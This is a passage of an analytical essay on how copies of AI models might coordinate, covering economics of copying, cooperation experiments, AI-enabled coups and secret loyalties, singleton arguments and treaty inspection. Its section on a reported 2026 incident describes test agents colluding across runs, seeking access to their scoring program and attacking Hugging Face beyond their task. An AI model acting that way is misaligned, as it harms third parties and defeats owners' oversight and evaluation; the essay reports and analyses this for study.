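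Resetting every copy to one template would prevent drift, but Hanson expected it to slow innovation. It may be hard to combine in one mind what a surgeon and a salesman have each learned, and the best all-rounder may be worse at each job than the best specialist in that job.

This objection is somewhat weaker for trained models, because a developer can collect records of the work of millions of copies and train the next version on all of them. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies staffed by AI, predicts that such firms will preserve and share every copy's practical knowledge. Sharing is currently slow, and most of what a copy learns never reaches the weights.

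Hanson's best point is that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with a fixed sum and stop running when it can no longer pay. The copies would have to accept these terms peacefully, which demands much less of them than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway for protection from other lineages, and applying the same rights within a lineage would require little more.

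Contracts work well for agreed deletion. They work less well for secret copying, which is hard to detect. They hardly work at all for seizing power, because courts won't enforce an agreement to overthrow them. Shulman had stressed piracy and political action as areas where superorganisms would have an advantage because the law can't help there.

Hanson thought all the workers in a trade might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a little better as a result. He saw no reason for this improvement to spread from trades to whole civilisations.

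### How large an organisation of copies could grow

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, expected a much bigger change. Companies gain from size but stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from conflicting aims, since managers have to monitor staff and staff spend time trying to impress managers. If every worker were an AI loyal to the chief executive, the costs of conflicting aims would disappear.

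A simple formula shows what the disagreement with Hanson depends on. Suppose a firm with n workers has a fixed cost F, and that coordinating each worker costs c for every worker in the firm. Then

cost per worker = F / n + c × n

which is lowest when n = √(F / c). If F is $1 million a year and c is $1, the best size is 1,000 workers. If shared aims halve c, the best size rises to only about 1,400. If they remove 99% of it, the best size is 10,000. Hanson is right if most of the cost of coordination comes from communication and local knowledge, and Dai is right if most of it comes from conflicts of interest. A large firm might also reduce the remaining cost by letting its divisions run as separate businesses and stepping in only occasionally.

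Dai adds that monopolies in different industries gain by merging. Suppose one company makes all the chips, another buys them to run all the data centres, neither has any other costs, and customers buy 12 − P units at a price of P dollars. If the chip maker sets its price first, it charges $6 per unit. The data-centre company then charges customers $9 and sells three units, and together the two companies make $27. A merged company would charge customers $6, sell six units and make $36. Human firms often forgo such gains because the merged company would be too hard to run.

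A government could forbid these mergers. But *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some countries might instead put all their productive resources under the control of copies of one AI, and outcompete countries that refused. The copies wouldn't have to care about one another as long as they were all loyal to the same person.

### Four different sources of unity

Suppose a house buyer and a house seller each hire a copy of the same model to bargain for them. If the copies merely have identical dispositions, they bargain in the same style and each tries to get the best deal for its own client. If they share a goal, such as enriching their lineage, they choose whatever price serves that goal and may cheat both clients. If they prefer their own kind, each still works for its client but gives the other copy a better deal than it would give a different model. If they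 obey a common owner, they follow the owner's orders, which may be to bargain honestly.

A lineage could hold some power of its own if its copies shared a goal or favored one another. Identical dispositions don't put anyone in charge, but they make the copies prone to failing together, and anyone who finds a way to manipulate one copy can manipulate them all. Copies that obey their owner add to that owner's power, so one lineage can contain a separate bloc for each owner.

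### Owners with loyal copies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this check. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a head of state or the head of an AI company could make those systems loyal to one person.

Loyal copies are more dangerous partly because they respond alike. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model fill the same posts and always make the same decision, that chance is 99%. But a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse them in all 1,000 posts. The risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on who decides how the model is trained, and whether anyone else can check.

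Davidson and his co-authors also warn about secret loyalties. An insider might train a model that appears to serve everyone but actually serves the insider. The company would own the copies and pay for their hardware, but the insider would control them.

### Cooperation games against copies

Being alike can alone lead copies to cooperate or keep them from cooperating. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer mattered more than its size. The two extremes aren't strictly comparable, because Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies while GPT-5 Nano also played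 other models.

Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. If two copies with these rates began by cooperating, they would cooperate on about 76% of their moves over ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%, so its copies would cooperate only about 1% of the time. Copies of either model would not need to know they were playing a copy to behave this way.

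These tendencies can also change from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Older and newer models in the same lineage may therefore not cooperate with each other.

To see whether models treat their copies differently, Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game in which two players each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally. A player who contributes C points when total contributions are T ends the round with

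(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But it may have reason to contribute if it expects its opponent to reason as it does. If each extra point it contributes goes with x extra points from its opponent, it gets back 0.8 × (1 + x) points, which is a profit when x is above 0.25. Philosophers dispute whether this is a good reason to contribute, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

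In the first two studies, each model played against a different model. Half the time the researchers told it that it faced "another AI agent", and half the time, falsely, that it faced itself. The table shows how much being told it faced itself changed a model's average contribution, in points per round. The first column in each pair covers games in which both players were told to put the common good first, and the second covers games in which both were told to put themselves first.

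| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, common good | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish players became more generous when told they were playing against themselves, while public-spirited players became less generous. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking players for their reasons and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. Most of the effect disappeared, and with two of the models, selfish players became less generous instead of more.

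In the third study, each model played in a group of four with three real copies of itself, and again only the label varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more under its own name when told to favour the common good, the opposite of its earlier behaviour. When told to be selfish, Qwen3 also gave up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. A strong, built-in loyalty to copies should have produced a more consistent pattern.

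*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for how similar their opponent was to them. A high score could lead them to cooperate, but models differed drastically in how they used it. When models instead judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it very similar to their own. If models formed blocs based on such judgments, the blocs might well include models from unrelated lineages.

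Labels can also affect whom a model believes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often 12 models went along with a majority of other agents. The rate was 13.3% when the others had no stated identity and 16.4% when they belonged to the same model family. The increase was not statistically significant, though the rate rose for 10 of the 12 models. Arbitrary group labels also raised the rate to 16.4%, which suggests that models respond to being in a group of any kind. The rate rose most, to 17.4%, when the experiment contrasted AI agents with humans. People respond far more strongly. In a classic experiment, their conformity rose from 32% to 58%.

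Identity labels do not necessarily help a team. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used the names of model families as group labels and found that they reduced cooperation. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) links favouritism to the stakes, the norms agents observe and their reputations, all of which can change while the model stays the same.

### Do models prefer their own work?

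Models might also favor their own kind when they judge text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and CEOs rather than with those of competitors. Earlier studies found that models rated their own writing above that of other models.

A model's preference for its own writing has at least two innocent explanations. The text may be better, or the model may like it because it is familiar. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that models still favour their own judgements, and those of related models, after researchers allow for quality. Familiarity is harder to rule out.

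One way to control for quality is to have several models choose among texts written by all of them. If model A picks its own text 70% of the time, but models B and C also pick A's text 70% of the time, A is just the better writer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) made this kind of comparison and found that models shared a preference for AI-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Together with the larger effect of contrasting AI with humans, this suggests that if language models do take sides, the division may be between AI and people rather than between model lineages.

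A model also has to recognise its copies before it can favour them. Long and Teplica describe conflicting evidence on whether models can do this. In one study, models could tell their own text from that of other models and people, and those trained to do it better also preferred their own text more. Another study found that models could not consistently recognise their own answers and tended to pick whichever answer seemed best.

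### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Laboratory games are small and artificial, but in July 2026 a much larger group of copies worked together without permission. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened.

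OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the attack, 533 agents had been in contact with the group for at least four hours, and over 90% of them took part. The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found one that refused to join for ethical reasons.

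Some of the behaviour resembles what Shulman predicted. Agents passed on their findings as their runs were ending. Others, sometimes under pressure from their peers, volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of completing their own tasks but would inform the rest. METR noticed no free-riding, although *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in public goods games. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the agents' conduct "peer altruism" and worries that a later group could draw more capable models into its cause.

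The agents' reasoning suggests that their motives were more mixed. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and counted the motives each one expressed, allowing for several per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
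| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

AI agents did the classifying and METR did not check it closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between 97 and 21 is wide. The agents expected the same kind of program to score them, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Anything one learned about the scorer could help all the others, so they had good reason to cooperate even if none cared what happened to the rest.

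Self-interest also explains some of the sacrifices. Several volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent abandoned a risky experiment when it judged the danger to its own task greater than the benefit. But a few accepted real losses. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to give it up, then agreed after others urged it to.

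The group also needed a good deal of organisation because, as Hanson argued, agents with the same mind still need rules. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait, and some disagreed over shared resources. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted a way to prove who had written a message.

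Training may also have contributed. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, they may have been applying a habit OpenAI had taught them for other purposes, or treating another agent's request like a user's instruction.

The agents' power also depended on machines they didn't own. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. But OpenAI reported that agents compromised more of its systems in the following week, so its control of its hardware was incomplete.

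### How to tell solidarity from similarity

The July agents had the same kind of task, expected the same scorer, and were nearly all copies of one model. Any of these similarities could have united them. The 95% figure doesn't show which one did, because it may only reflect how many copies of each model OpenAI was running.

A better test would give agents tasks that conflict, so that one can succeed only if another fails. Cooperation based on a common interest should then stop. If agents kept helping at a cost to themselves, the next step would be to find out whether they favoured their own lineage or helped everyone. Their treatment of copies and strangers isn't enough to show this, because some models may be easier or more rewarding to help. The comparison needs a third model as a judge:

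own-kind preference = (A's help to A − A's help to B) − (C's help to A − C's help to B)

A model's preference for its own copies can be measured by comparing how it treats them with how a third model treats them. Suppose model A helps its own copies in 80% of cases and model B in 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. If model C helps A in 75% of cases and B in 55%, the gap is the same, so A's preference for its own copies is 20 − 20 = 0 points, and A's copies are just better partners. If C helps A and B equally often, A's preference is the full 20 points.

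Researchers would also have to vary what agents are told about their opponents separately from whether those opponents are copies, so that some agents mistake copies for strangers and others mistake strangers for copies. Long and Teplica tried all four combinations, but used two players when the opponents were strangers and four when they were copies, so their studies can't fully separate the effects. If agents respond only to what they are told, a different model could join the bloc by claiming to be a copy.

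Finally, an owner could order the agents to stop helping one another. If they obeyed even when helping would benefit the lineage, the owner would still control the bloc. Agents that kept helping one another in secret would be acting for themselves or for the lineage. Repeating the test with conflicting tasks could show which.

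## Limiting copying, and whether that takes a single authority

A company that controls its model's weights can limit copying of that model, and a superorganism whose members share an aim can limit its own copying, but neither can limit copying by its rivals. A government can limit copying by everyone within its borders, though competition with other governments may then force it to drop those limits. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a singleton could escape this pressure.

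### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom feared two outcomes of free copying. In one, uploaded minds save money by handing over arithmetic, then language and finally their own decisions to specialised software, until no whole minds remain and perhaps nothing is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but only work, because those that spend time on friendship, art or play fall behind. He calls agents that keep up such activities eudaemonic. In outline, Bostrom's argument runs as follows:

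1. Eudaemonic agents may be less productive than agents that only work.
2. Where anyone may copy freely, the more productive agents multiply and the others end up with little or nothing.
3. A society can prevent this only by changing which agents prosper, for example by taxing some kinds and subsidising others.
4. A society that does so produces less than it could, so it falls behind rivals that don't.
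5. Selection therefore starts again between societies, and only an authority without outside rivals can stop it.

Bostrom offers the first premise only as a possibility. To support the third, he considers whether a society could stop purely competitive agents from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes to a mind, but learning and new combinations of abilities would still produce new types. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure. He also doesn't expect private spending to protect eudaemonic agents. Competitive agents might rob them or lobby for favourable laws, the eudaemonic agents' own values might drift, and everyone who wanted them to survive might leave others to pay for it.

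The pressure between societies could take effect early. A society that expects to fall behind may drop its protections before any rival overtakes it.

Bostrom also suggests that less efficient agents might survive a struggle for resources because, unlike plants and animals, they can form alliances. Suppose two blocs each have 48% of all military power and a eudaemonic group has the other 4%. Either bloc would offer a lot for the group's support. If minds could prove, by letting others scan them, that they were permanently committed to an alliance, the winners could not abandon their weaker partners afterwards. But the group would have little to bargain with if one bloc already had 60%. Bostrom adds that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, created through a war.

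His definition of a singleton includes a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. The argument therefore supports worldwide control, but not necessarily a world government. A treaty between rivals would be enough if it covered everyone and lasted.

### What a limit on copies costs

The stricter a society's limits, the faster it falls behind. In the earlier worked example, 100,000 copies produce a net gain of $100,000 an hour (the value of their work minus the cost of running them). The table shows what happens if a country allows fewer copies and blocks imports of AI work. The last column assumes that a rival of equal size has no limit and that each economy grows in proportion to its net gain.

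| Copies allowed | Hourly pay per copy | Net gain per hour | Doublings of the limited economy before the rival has 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (no limit) | $1.00 | $100,000 | Never |
| 81,000 | $1.11 | $99,000 | 656 |
| 25,000 | $2.00 | $75,000 | 20 |
| 10,000 | $3.16 | $53,200 | 7.5 |

A mild limit gives up almost nothing but also barely raises pay, because the copies it rules out do work worth little more than they cost to run. A limit that doubles pay gives up a quarter of the gain, and the rival then needs 20 doublings to reach 99%. That takes 20 years if the limited economy doubles every year, but less than two years if it doubles every month. Shulman, who thought emulations might double the economy in weeks, expected countries with strict rules to abandon them or lose to countries without them.

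If the country lets in AI work from abroad, a limit may achieve even less. Two equal countries that share one market would together run 200,000 copies, each earning $1 an hour. If one country allows only 10,000, owners can run the remaining 190,000 in the other, and pay stays at $1 in both.

Societies today keep many costly rules without rivals displacing them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. The paper suggests that this freedom depends on two conditions that may not last. Incomes are now far above subsistence, which leaves room for waste, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out unprofitable practices. Neither condition would hold in a Malthusian economy whose technology had stopped improving.

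### Strong defences and few owners

A society can fall behind others and still survive if nobody can conquer it. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farming had spread across the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Even a much poorer country can be hard to attack. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but as Assadi notes, its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

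Strong defences would weaken the last step of Bostrom's argument, because a society that had them could protect its way of life without controlling anyone else. But those defences would protect only what the society already held. Competitors could still take most of any unclaimed resources, which Bostrom counts as a disaster in itself.

Without a law, having few hardware owners does little to limit copying unless they collude. In the worked example, only a single supplier substantially reduced the number of copies. Having few owners does make a legal limit easier to enforce, because a government has fewer companies to inspect. This would stop working if AI models could spread without people deciding to copy them.

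### Inspectors copied from every party

Rivals sometimes limit themselves without a central authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey restricted the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Assadi uses this case, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, to argue that coordination doesn't always need a state.

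Fishers can see a boat in the wrong place, but nobody can see from outside how many copies a data centre is running. A country that let foreign inspectors in might expose its military secrets. Shulman proposed a solution that depends on copying:

- Each party to the treaty supplies copies of minds it trusts, and these work as a joint team.
- The team runs inside a program whose code everyone can read and which protects the inspectors from tampering.
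- All its members see the same evidence, and each can raise the alarm independently.
- Their messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide secrets in them.
- After an inspection, the program resets the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they saw.

If each daily inspection reported only "violation" or "no violation", a year of reports could carry at most 365 bits, about as much information as 46 typed characters. Even a weapons laboratory might accept a leak that small.

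Using several lineages also protects against failures that copies of one model tend to share. If three unrelated models each had an independent 10% chance of missing a hidden group of copies, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time.

A harder problem is whether the parties could trust the software. In 2015, entrants in an annual contest for malicious code that looks harmless wrote programs for nuclear disarmament that would check whether an object was really a warhead. According to Assadi, the winner's code secretly changed the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country could have used this code to get credit for dismantling fakes.

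Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discuss the same danger for "treaty bots", AI systems that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. A party with less expertise might miss a flaw that the other had planted. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less expert party could design the bot and the more expert one inspect it, if the less expert party can build a good enough bot.

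Inspectors must also know where the computers are. Large data centres are hard to hide, but small models may soon be able to run and spread on everyday devices. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers and warn that cryptography could make some activity easier to conceal.

Finally, the parties need a reason to comply. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The stronger country can use its gains to demand more next year. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. Deposits might work for a pollution treaty, but are unlikely to deter a government that expects cheating to give it control of the world. Inspectors would have to catch such a government while it was still weak enough to stop. If the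 number of its AI copies doubled every week, a four-week delay would give it 16 times as many.

### If every power can copy the winner

Bostrom assumes that powers with aims other than growth lose ground. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to doubt this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He argues that if one group finds a good way to gain resources and influence, others can usually adopt it. Each group then grows in proportion to what it started with, so their shares stay the same and a world with many powers continues to have many.

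The mathematical essay *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves a version of this for games in which players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose 90 players form one coalition and ten form another. The 90 can split into nine groups of ten, each choosing its moves the same way the rival ten do. All ten groups then have equal expected shares, so the 90 together expect 90% of the total.

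The smaller coalition has no such guarantee. In another of the essay's games, players choose from a list of options, and only those who pick the most popular one receive anything. With 100 options, the 90 can secretly agree on one at random, which leaves the other ten with an expected 0.1% of the total. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano accepts that majorities can copy minorities' strategies but not the reverse. In a world of ten equal powers, the theorem would not protect one of them if the other nine combined against it.

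Real strategies can also be hard to copy. A power with cheap electricity can follow plans that would ruin one without it. A group may gain influence through obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour its values. A group may also find a strategy too unpleasant to copy. One participant in the online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* notes that a group might have to defend itself by living in a sealed bunker and avoiding outside ideas.

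The main objection in that discussion is that the total the powers divide isn't fixed. They can waste resources competing, as in the race for space, and a cautious power can't copy a ruthless one's threats. The total may also depend on how concentrated the resources are. If the value of resources rose with the square of their amount, powers with 60 and 40 units would get 3,600 and 1,600, while a single owner of all 100 would get 10,000. Each power would then have a strong reason to merge with the other or conquer it.

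Christiano's argument is still a useful starting point, because anyone who predicts that one power will win must explain why the others can't copy what it does. It doesn't solve the problem of copying AI agents, though. If every power adopts whatever grows fastest, they all fill their hardware with copies, and pay falls everywhere to the cost of running a copy. Many powers survive, but none can spend resources on other aims until the race is over, which is when patient settlers plan to pursue theirs.

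### How likely is a future that nobody chose?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming is a past example. Early farmers were worse fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers won most conflicts over territory.

In Assadi's analysis, three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If at least one of them is necessary, then

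P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working, if the earlier ones have failed, gets a minimum risk of 12.5%. With an 80% chance for each, the minimum is 0.8%. Both figures assume that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. Dismissing the danger therefore requires being very confident about at least one safeguard or fairly confident about all three.

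The true probability could be well above the minimum, because a safeguard only makes choice possible. A world government might decide not to limit copying, or might collapse after a million years and leave most of the future to its competing successors. The probability could also be below the minimum if societies can protect what they value without giving up much, as with the mild limit in the table. Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be.

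### Votes and guaranteed incomes

AI models today can't vote or claim benefits. If governments gave copyable minds these rights without changing the rules, whoever copied fastest would gain the most from them. In a country with 100 million voters, one mind that doubled its number of copies every day would outnumber the other voters after 27 days, if it could get the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

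As one remedy, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people who copy themselves share their vote with their copies. Someone who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Copying would bring no political gain, because votes would be allotted to each lineage rather than to each copy. The rule is less fair to copies that have lived apart for decades and no longer agree. It also needs a provision for newly designed minds that aren't copies of any voter.

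A reader's comment on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulations, argues that the law would have to either restrict copying severely or deny most copies the vote.

A guaranteed income creates a similar problem. If a government divides $2 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, each gets $20,000. Running a copy at $1 an hour costs $8,760 a year. If copies qualify too, each new one at first brings in $11,240 a year more than it costs, even if it does no work. Copying stops paying only when there are 228 million claimants and everyone's income has fallen to $8,760. If running costs fall by 90%, it stops paying at 2.28 billion claimants with $876 each, which few people could live on.

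Bostrom argued that economic growth could not make such a scheme work. Even if settlers spread through space at the speed of light, the resources they added each year would grow only with the square of time, while an unrestricted population of copies could grow exponentially.

Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a world in which people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Governments would surely restrict reproduction there, so they might fairly do the same for minds that can be copied as easily. One option is to require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond that covers its needs. At 5% interest, a bond of $175,200 would pay for the $1-an-hour copy indefinitely. This requirement protects the public budget but favours creators who already have capital.

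Another option is to issue a fixed number of permits. At the table's limit of 10,000 copies, each permit is worth $2.16 an hour, and together they are worth about $21,600 an hour. If the government auctions the permits, the public receives this money. If it gives them to existing companies, those companies collect this money as rent, much as the group that fenced the best land did.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If the economy grew a million-fold, the human share would be 100 times today's total output. The arrangement would be hard to maintain when humans are a tiny minority. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, but this would give enormous power to whoever designed those minds.

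### The danger of an authority that can limit copying

To limit copying everywhere, an authority would need to know what was running on nearly every powerful computer and be able to stop it. It could use the same abilities to find and silence its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global tyranny. A singleton would have no rival states to defeat it or take in people fleeing it, as can happen with oppressive governments today.

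AI would also remove some internal checks. Bostrom and Shulman warn that despots with loyal AI systems would have less need to satisfy the public or the rest of the elite. They recommend that several parties jointly supervise any autonomous police or army. Shulman's inspection teams would provide some of this protection, because no single party would control them. If one party could secretly change the inspectors' software, however, it might gain sole control while five governments still appeared to share it.

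Even honest joint control could serve its members at everyone else's expense. In the worked example, the limit of 25,000 copies that doubles pay is also the limit a profit-seeking cartel would choose. Outsiders could not tell from the limit alone whether the powers wanted to slow a dangerous race or to keep prices high and newcomers out. They would learn more from seeing who received the money and whether new members could join on equal terms.

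Bostrom's argument is about the long run and doesn't establish that anyone should build a singleton soon. A country would give up so little by keeping a mild limit that it could do so for a long time without global control. If strict limits became necessary, a treaty that only let inspectors count copies would be less dangerous than a world government with general powers, and easier to abandon if it went wrong. Waiting is also risky, because Shulman thought that powers would have to reach an agreement before settlers spread too far into space for anyone to enforce it.
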